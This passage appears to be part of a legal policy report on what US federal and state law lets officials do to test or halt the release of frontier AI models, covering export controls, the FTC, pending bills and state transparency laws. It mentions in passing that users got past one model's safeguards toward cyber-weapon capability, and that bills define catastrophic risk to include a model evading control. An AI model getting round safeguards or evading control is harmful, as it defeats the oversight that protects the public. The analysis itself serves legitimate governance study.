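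A future president could probably use Title VII to ask for test results again, but a demand for the model itself would be much harder to defend. Ball and Frazier conclude that compelled disclosure of a model doesn't fit neatly into any part of the Act, though an official might argue that a model is company property open to inspection. They also reject the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934 as sources of authority, because they think courts would find either interpretation too strained. They propose a voluntary test of two or three weeks by CAISI, after which CISA would help organisations that the model might endanger.

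Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, considers the government's legal position somewhat stronger. Biden's order makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act doesn't apply to AI at all, although whether each demand is lawful is a separate question.

Rozenshtein was writing about Title I, which is far more coercive. It lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders, make a company accept a contract, and "allocate" goods and services for national defence. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use Title I because Anthropic would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

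The government's power to have its orders filled first is well established, but it would only get evaluators the product that everybody else can buy. They would usually want an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, which the company doesn't sell to anyone. Under the Act's regulations, a company can normally refuse an order for "an item not supplied", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Some agencies believe they can force companies to make new products. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly.

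The power to allocate might come closer to letting the president stop a release, since the president could try to dictate who receives a model and on what conditions. Presidents have barely used it since the Korean War. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk" in the dispute over the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording gives the government the stronger case. Using the Act to hold back a new model for safety reasons would be harder to justify, because Congress wrote it to get goods to the military, not to keep them from the public.

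A developer would also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency to use a power of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The doctrine would be easy to use against the Act, a Korean War statute that doesn't mention AI or safety tests. But companies might comply before a court could rule, because refusing an order under the Act can be a crime. Rozenshtein thinks a company would likely obey under protest and ask a judge for an emergency order within days.

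The information power also has an expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the Act's few permanent sections, and this power isn't among them. A draft stopgap funding bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included another extension of the Act. Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September, and its funding runs to 11 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The Act's extension probably ends on the same day, in which case the information power will lapse then unless Congress renews it.

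### Export controls

The government has had only one clear success in taking a frontier model offline, and it used export control law to do it. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including those on Anthropic's own staff, could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

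The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company and takes effect immediately. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. On 26 June it exempted some trusted partners, and on 30 June it withdrew the requirement, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

#### Is access to a model an export?

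Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the legal framework "facially plausible" but finds that its strength depends on what the department was trying to control. A model's weights fit the law best because they are technology that someone can send abroad. Ordinary customers never receive the weights, though, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees. The department could also try to control dangerous answers by arguing that instructions for a cyberattack are information "necessary" to use a controlled tool. A ban on all foreign use would be the broadest control and has the weakest legal support.

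The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against that broadest version. The rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights or the source code. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The department's best reply is probably that a competitor can extract some of the technology through distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. The article doubts this reply would work, because engineers can also partly reverse-engineer compiled software, yet the rules on foreigners inside the country exempt it.

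Mayer Brown adds that the bureau told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill extending the law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked the power. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but it covered every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for such a wide restriction.

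Four House members from both parties asked whether the Commerce Department had consulted other agencies and the public, as the 2018 export control statute requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House hearing in July that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

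Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The department dropped the licence requirement a week later, so the court may never rule on that argument. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* had already noted that easing the restrictions did little to settle whether export controls were a suitable tool.

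#### What export controls don't provide

A licence requirement doesn't entitle officials to examine a model, but they could make testing a condition of granting a licence. That would come close to compelled testing for any company that wants foreign customers. A company could still refuse and sell only to US citizens and permanent residents, if it had a reliable way to check who its customers were.

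The June dispute also shows the value of tests that both sides accept. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had shown that users could get past Fable's safeguards and reach something like a cyber weapon, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow, and that the flaws it exposed were minor, already known to the government, and within reach of other companies' public models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) blames the lack of a trusted, standard way to evaluate such claims, which leaves officials with emergency controls and private pressure. The criticism seems fair, because an agreed test would have narrowed the argument to what the model could do, even if it might not have ended it.

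### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can demand documents, written answers and testimony during an investigation.

The FTC can use these powers to get the results of tests a company has already run, including tests on an unreleased model if they are relevant to the investigation. It might also demand a copy of a model's weights, arguing that they are electronic files like any others. A company would answer that Congress authorized the agency to collect evidence, not to run experiments on a product. If the company refuses a demand, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. Courts usually do so when the subject is within the agency's authority and the request is reasonably relevant and specific, so a company would have a better chance of defeating a demand for weights than one for test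 reports.

The FTC's ban on deception could give some legal force to voluntary promises. A developer that tells customers it tests every model for hacking ability, and then skips the tests, may be deceiving them. The same could apply to public promises of outside audits under the September accord. But the ban wouldn't require a developer to test anything, and a developer could avoid this risk by promising less.

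To stop a release, the FTC would have to persuade a federal judge that the company was breaking the law or about to break it. If it called the practice unfair, it would have to show that the practice was likely to cause consumers substantial injury, that they couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits didn't outweigh it. That would be hard before anyone had used the model, particularly if the likely victims of a cyberattack were hospitals rather than the developer's own customers.

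The FTC has more latitude in a settlement. In its 2012 privacy settlement, Facebook agreed to independent assessments every two years for 20 years. An AI company could similarly agree to independent safety testing to end an investigation. The FTC could then enforce that commitment, but only against that company.

### Conditions on government contracts

Federal agencies can require testing in their contracts. An agency could buy only models that CAISI has tested without their safeguards, and a company that wanted the contract would have to agree to the testing. This needs less legal authority than a rule for the whole industry, because the government is acting as a customer. But it doesn't bind a company that turns the contract down, and a contract for one version of a model wouldn't normally control when the company releases another version to the public.

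The Pentagon has so far used its contracts mainly to reduce restrictions on its own use of AI. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that all defence contracts for AI permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits, the department labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Rozenshtein considers that label legally dubious, and Anthropic has sued to overturn it.

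A similar threat could strongly pressure a developer to accept testing. But the closer a condition comes to controlling what a company does for its other customers, the weaker its legal basis. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not use funding to make organisations adopt its views outside the programme it was paying for. A requirement to test the model the government is buying should be consistent with that ruling, but a ban on selling an untested model to anyone else might not be.

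### The First Amendment

Developers could also argue that compelled testing violates their freedom of speech. Rozenshtein raises this argument about forced retraining. If a company's choices in training a model are like an editor's, an order to remove the model's safeguards makes the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithms for selecting content are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that principle extends. Other lawyers argue that AI companies don't exercise First Amendment rights when they train their models.

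The objection seems fairly weak against confidential testing. A developer that lends officials a helpful-only version it has already built isn't publishing anything, and nobody would mistake the model's answers for the company's opinions. The objection would be stronger if the government required the company to build such a version, or to publish a contested judgement about how dangerous its model is.

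A ban on release raises the most serious problem, because courts are very suspicious of orders that stop speech in advance. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech. A company seeking to publish its weights could cite that case, though the government would reply that weights are a working tool that few people could read. Even if a court agreed with the company, the government could win by showing that the danger is grave enough and the restriction narrow enough.

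Congress could remove most of the objections about agency power by passing a clear statute, but a statute can't override the First Amendment. Keeping the power to require testing separate from any power to ban models would therefore make the testing power more secure, because a court could strike down one and leave the other.

### The worked case under federal law

The company in the example used three times the training-compute threshold in Biden's order, so section 4.2 would have required it to report its plans, security measures and test results. Today it has no general duty to send the federal government anything before release.

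The company can still take part in the June scheme. The order sets no deadline for the NSA to say whether a model is covered. If the company asks today, the NSA takes a week to answer and the government then uses its full 30 days, the review ends on day 37, a week after the planned release. The company can keep its launch date by offering a shorter review, or decline to take part. If it has an agreement with CAISI, it can also supply a version without safeguards so that CAISI can run tests on biological and chemical weapons, which the June scheme doesn't cover.

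If the company declines, officials who are worried about the model have these options:

| Tool | What it could achieve by day 30 | The main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | A demand for existing test results | If today is 5 December 2026, the power probably lapses on day 6 unless Congress renews it |
| FTC investigation | Documents and perhaps testimony | The company can contest the demand, and a court may not rule in time |
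| Contract conditions | A test, if the company wants federal business | The company can give up the contract |
| Export control letter | An immediate halt to foreign access | The company can sue, and can keep selling to Americans if it can identify them |

Only the export control letter could realistically disrupt the launch. The Commerce Department could send it on day 29 without holding a hearing or testing the model. If the company checks its customers no better than Anthropic did, it would have to cancel the launch in the United States as well.

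## What would the bills in Congress require?

Bills before Congress would give the federal government some of the authority it lacks, but none had become law by early December 2026. One bill would make developers submit their most capable models to the Energy Department for testing. Another would make the largest developers hire licensed private organisations to check their safety work, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a release in an emergency.

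Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in September 2025. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, published a discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act in March 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In July they turned its safety provisions into a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). All four proposals use a threshold of 10^26 operations, as Biden's order did.

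| Authority | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Blackburn draft | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | None; the government runs the tests | General duty of care | Large developers must follow their own published plans for assessing models | The same, with federal minimum requirements for the plans |
| Duty to report | Code, data and weights, on request | Disclosures linked to the testing programme | Risk assessments and results, published by release day | The same |
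| Duty to be audited | None | For political bias | Every six months, by a licensed organisation | Yearly for large developers; also at least every six months by a licensed organisation for the very largest |
| Power to test | Energy Department | Energy Department | None, but CAISI could order an extra audit | None, but the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment |
| Power to stop release | Only if the developer doesn't cooperate | None in the official summary | None, apart from court orders to comply | Emergency orders |

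### Testing by the Energy Department

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Every developer above the threshold would have to take part and, on request, supply its code, training data and model weights. Under the bill, a developer includes any company that has taken steps to start a training run, so the department could ask for a model long before its release. The European Commission's powers at that stage are much less certain.

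The programme would offer classified tests, in which skilled attackers would try to get past a model's safeguards. The department would then send the developer a formal report on the risks it found.

A company that didn't take part, or withheld what the department asked for, could not release its model. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. At the minimum rate, a year of violations would cost a company with $20 billion in annual revenue less than 2% of that revenue.

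Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* correctly describes the bill as forcing developers to submit models for testing before release, but the bill doesn't make release depend on the results. A developer that cooperated could apparently still release a model that did badly. The bill also doesn't define participation or limit how long the tests can take. The department could argue that a company hasn't participated until the tests are finished, which would let officials delay a release with no time limit. A developer would reply that Congress would have written a waiting period if it had wanted one.

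The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In the first 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight. It would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization".

Blackburn's draft includes an Energy Department programme with the same name, according to her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act bill sets direction for future US AI regulation* (2026) reports that participation would be compulsory above 10^26 operations. Manatt, another law firm, describes a looser trigger in *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, under which regulators could decide that a system exceeded a threshold for capability, scale or risk. The fixed number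 is probably the main trigger, because it matches the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and, as Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) notes, Blackburn's draft borrows from colleagues in both parties.

### How licensed verification would work

Obernolte and Trahan would have private bodies, rather than government testers, judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. These independent verification organisations would hold federal licences. The arrangement resembles financial auditing, in which a company hires its own auditor but must choose a licensed one.

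The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would have 180 days to write licensing rules. An applicant for a licence would submit a plan describing its benchmarks, methods and staff, and how it would keep up with the technology. Before granting a licence, the under secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.

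Only "very large" developers would have to hire a licensed organisation. These are companies that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The developer would choose the organisation and presumably pay it, though the bill doesn't state who pays. The under secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding.

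The bill also requires a separate yearly audit of whether large developers follow their own safety plans, and it forbids developers from making payment for that audit depend on the result. It doesn't repeat this rule for licensed organisations, which would have just as much reason to please a client, so the under secretary would need to add it by regulation.

**Access.** The developer would have to give the organisation access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for the assessment. The developer could impose narrow security and confidentiality rules, and the organisation would have to describe any important limits in its report. The bill doesn't expressly mention weights or a helpful-only version here, but elsewhere it lists model weights, training data and source code when describing the kinds of access that states could no longer require. A developer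 might therefore argue that Congress had left weights out on purpose, although "systems" is probably broad enough to include them.

At least every six months, the organisation would send a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so that the developer could not see it first and have it softened. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about any problems, and the organisation would then have seven days to give its opinion of that response. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send its formal response to the under secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report.

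If new information undermined an earlier finding, the organisation would have seven days to file a supplementary report. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident.

Under the June draft, CAISI would have licensed the organisations and received their reports. The July bill gives both jobs to the under secretary and doesn't mention CAISI.

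### Can a bad report delay a release?

The FRONTIER Act would not require an assessment before each release, so a company could release a model between two reports. If a report found the safeguards inadequate, the developer would have to respond in writing, but the penalty clause doesn't list failure to fix the problem. The under secretary's regulations could address "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might partly close this gap.

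The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that leave a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. An organisation might therefore have to weigh a model's value to medical research against a small chance that it would help someone start a pandemic. Two organisations could easily reach different conclusions from the same test results.

A court could also stop a release by enforcing a developer's own promises. Large developers would have to publish a safety plan and comply with it, and the attorney general could ask a court to enforce that duty. If a company had promised not to release a model that gave amateurs real help with a biological weapon, a judge could hold it to that promise. A judge could enforce less of a vague plan, so much would depend on the federal minimum requirements.

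#### Emergency orders

The strongest power would go to the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, engaging in serious harmful conduct without human oversight, or evading control.

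A licensed organisation that found such a danger would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could also act without a referral, and against any developer above the compute threshold. The bill doesn't give the secretary a separate right to test the model, so the secretary would have to rely on evidence from other sources, such as the developer or an assessment.

The secretary could start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without advance notice if the danger left no time for it. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings. The developer could ask for a hearing, but could not challenge a provisional order in court unless it claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

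The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to hold back a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would probably rule out another export control letter on those grounds, but officials could still cite a different concern, such as foreign spying.

### What changed between the draft and the bill

| Subject | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
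|---|---|---|
| Who must hire a licensed organisation | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| When that duty begins | One year after enactment | One year after the first licence for an organisation with capacity to take on the work, or later for companies that qualify later |
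| Where an organisation reports imminent danger | The attorney general, within seven days | The commerce secretary, within 72 hours |
| Emergency orders | None | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Expiry | Three years after enactment | None |

The bill is stronger than the draft in an emergency but requires fewer companies to hire a licensed organisation. A developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one under the draft, but would need only the yearly compliance audit under the bill.

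Under the draft, companies could have had to hire licensed organisations before any existed. The new start date fixes this, but the duty would never begin if no organisation qualified. Even with a prompt start, the draft would have provided only about two years of audits before the law expired.

The bill also treats the organisations more fairly. The draft would have required CAISI to revoke an organisation's licence if a model the organisation had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The bill makes an exception if the organisation had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

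The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, about ten times the centre's reported budget. But its confidentiality clause would have barred governments from regulating a company on the basis of information that the company had given the centre. Read literally, the clause might have stopped officials from acting on some of the audit material that the draft required.

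### Why preemption divides supporters

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same matter. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier safety laws, so a federal bill that preempts them could weaken some existing protections while adding others.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no preemption clause. Blackburn's draft would override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but not laws that apply to everyone, according to a National Law Review description of an earlier outline.

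The Great American AI Act draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of any AI model. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Because the clause covered models of every size, while the new federal duties applied only above 10^26 operations, developers of smaller models could have been exempt from both the state development laws and the new federal duties.

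The FRONTIER Act's clause covers fewer subjects but would be permanent. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside audits, incident reporting, and disclosure about catastrophic risks. It isn't clear whether "new" exempts existing state laws or covers any duty beyond the federal ones. On a literal reading, a state might still be able to require a developer to run its own tests, but not require it to hand over the results.

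The timing also favours developers. The ban on state rules would take effect on enactment, but large developers would have at least a year before they needed a federal safety plan or a compliance audit. The licensed assessments would begin even later.

Companies want a single set of national rules. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter of the draft, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could make the United States fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That figure depends on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of the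 $600 billion is tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate is weak evidence about what safety audits would cost.

Labour and safety groups object that Congress would be restricting the states that acted first. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, said in a statement reported by MeriTalk that she would applaud serious regulation of dangerous AI but that limiting states' power to act was "not acceptable". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called state lawmakers a "backstop" while Congress has stalled. The Senate showed similar doubts in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

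As a compromise, Trahan released a summary on 19 November of a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a federal floor and leave more protective state laws in place. This addresses much of the unions' objection but gives companies less uniformity than they wanted. It may also lose Republican votes, because the sponsors had promoted the original bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

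### Other objections

Some safety advocates think the House proposals require too little of developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants audits for all frontier developers, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would exempt developers below its revenue and spending thresholds, even if their models were as capable as those of the developers it covers.

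Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, defends the thresholds as a way to regulate only a handful of companies. The thresholds keep costs down for small firms, but they make less sense for catastrophic risk, because a model's ability to help with a weapon doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. The emergency power, which has no revenue test, partly makes up for this.

The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal proposal so far. The act would give the government the clearest power to stop a release, but the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give it much more power to test models.

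Blackburn's draft drew criticism from the other direction. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) argued that its core provisions would damage American technological leadership, and singled out a study of whether to nationalise AI laboratories. Blackburn says the draft would replace conflicting state laws with "one federal rulebook" without giving AI companies an "amnesty". Tech Policy Press's *Trump and GOP lawmakers push for new national AI legislation* reads the testing programme as an attempt to reassure people worried about losing state safety rules.

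### Where the bills stand after the midterms

The Senate referred the Hawley-Blumenthal bill to its Commerce Committee in September 2025. Blackburn's proposal is still a discussion draft. Obernolte and Trahan split up their proposal, and eleven bills containing most of it passed the House Science Committee in July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By 29 November, Trahan had not released the full text of the revised bill, which makes a vote this year unlikely. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

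Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. That should help bills with stronger audits and a federal floor. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which is 67 in the Senate if all senators vote. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, sees bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

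Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a rival to the FRONTIER Act that would cover testing, auditing and disclosure and set its own federal floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu also wants to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before this Congress ends. That bill would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown after certain incidents. But it covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face.

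### The worked case if the bills were law

The company in the example, which plans to release its model in 30 days, would be above the compute threshold in all four proposals. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, it would have had to join the Energy Department's programme when it began preparing the training run. If the department asked for the weights today, the company would have to supply them. It could then release the model on day 30, unless the department successfully argued that unfinished tests meant the company hadn't fully participated in the programme.

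If the FRONTIER Act were fully in force and the company counted as very large, it would have to publish its risk assessments and their results by day 30. If its licensed organisation found weak safeguards but no imminent danger, the company could send a written response and keep its launch date.

A more alarming finding could stop the launch. If the organisation decided on day 20 that the model would help amateurs make a deadly virus, it would have to alert the commerce secretary by day 23. If the secretary served a provisional order on day 25 and the company asked for a hearing the same day, the secretary would have to decide by day 55. The order would lapse by day 62 unless a final one replaced it. A final order issued on day 62 would block the release until day 152, and the secretary could renew it if the danger remained.

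## What do US state laws require before release?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring developers of frontier models to publish a safety report by the day they release a model. Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit from 2028. None of these laws prescribes a particular test or lets officials run one. A state can go further by suing a developer, because a judge can order the company to hand over evidence or change its conduct.

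### The duties the three laws share

California's legislature wrote SB 53, which the other two states adapted. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

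All three laws cover general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such models and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

When a developer of any size releases a frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. The definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same as in the FRONTIER Act.

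The report is due "before, or concurrently with" the release, so a company can publish it at the same time as the model, and officials have no right to read it earlier. A limited release counts too, because the laws cover any supply of a model to outsiders for their use, unless it is mainly for them to evaluate the model.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but the safety framework and audit start on 1 January 2028 |
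| Published by release | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report, with machine-readable summaries |
| Filed with the state before release | Nothing about the new model | Statement of ownership and contacts, renewed every two years | Statement of ownership and contacts, renewed every year |
| Tests prescribed | None | None | None |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
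| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; a state office can fine companies that don't file the statement | Attorney general; a state agency can fine companies that don't file the statement |
| Main penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

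The main penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up that trained a model above the threshold would have to publish the basic report, but none of the three laws sets a fine for not publishing it.

### Why SB 53 gives the state no power to test

GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the full statute, which requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, its plan for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer assesses whether a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews those assessments and safeguards before deciding to release the model or use it extensively internally.

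The company chooses the tests and the threshold for concern, but it must follow those choices once it has published them. If it says in its framework that it will test whether every model could help someone with biological weapons, it breaks the law by skipping that test.

This amounts to an indirect and rather weak duty to test. A company probably has to do some assessment of its models, because the statute defines a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". But it could avoid outside evaluation, because although the framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties, the statute doesn't expressly rule out saying it uses none.

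California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents. Large developers also send it summaries of their assessments of risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries may be the state's first official warning about an unreleased model. But the statute doesn't let the office ask for the model, its weights or a helpful-only version, or order more tests if a summary looks worrying.

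The attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its framework, failing to publish or report, or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the statute doesn't give the attorney general access to the model. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, though they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years. The attorney general could try to subpoena the unredacted version during an investigation.

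The state may depend heavily on employees to report a skipped test. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they tell the attorney general about a violation or a serious danger. New York's law has no such protection, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The fines are small for the companies involved. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU could fine it up to 3%. Such a company may worry more about bad publicity, or about a broken promise being used as evidence in a larger lawsuit.

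### What California dropped from SB 1047

California nearly enacted a much stricter law in 2024, SB 1047, also written by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft, and a way to shut the model down completely.

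Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer would also have had to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat its tests. The bill would have banned release if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the ban. Yearly outside audits would have begun in 2026.

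The bill would have required companies to test their models and be audited, and it would have banned dangerous releases. The company would have judged the risk first, as it does under the EU's code of practice, but a California court could have overruled that judgement.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, a year before signing SB 53. He said its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that its requirements did not depend on whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes his call for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then set up a group of experts, whose report recommended transparency and protection for whistleblowers.

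The objection about size applies at least as well to SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold and reserved its main duties for companies with high revenue. But SB 53 is easier to defend on this point because it mostly requires disclosure. If a small model below the threshold is dangerous, the public doesn't get a report on it, whereas under SB 1047 the model would have been exempt from a ban on dangerous releases.

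SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and the ban on releases with unreasonable risk. Critics had called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

The final text of SB 53 dropped a proposal to let the attorney general update the rules. Instead, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the main definitions each year, and the legislature decides whether to make them. If a new training method produces dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, California will need another statute to cover them.

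### New York's filing requirement

New York's legislators also passed a ban on dangerous releases in June 2025 and then replaced it. That version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have prohibited developers from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the ban in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) because it would have given the state recourse against a company that failed to protect the public.

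Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version repealed the earlier text before that text took effect and replaced it with a law close to California's, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Unlike California's law, it requires a large developer to describe its framework "in detail", but the developer still chooses its own tests.

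From 1 January 2027, New York also prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's owners, offices and contacts. A company that files it and pays its share of the regulator's costs can release a model regardless of the model's risks.

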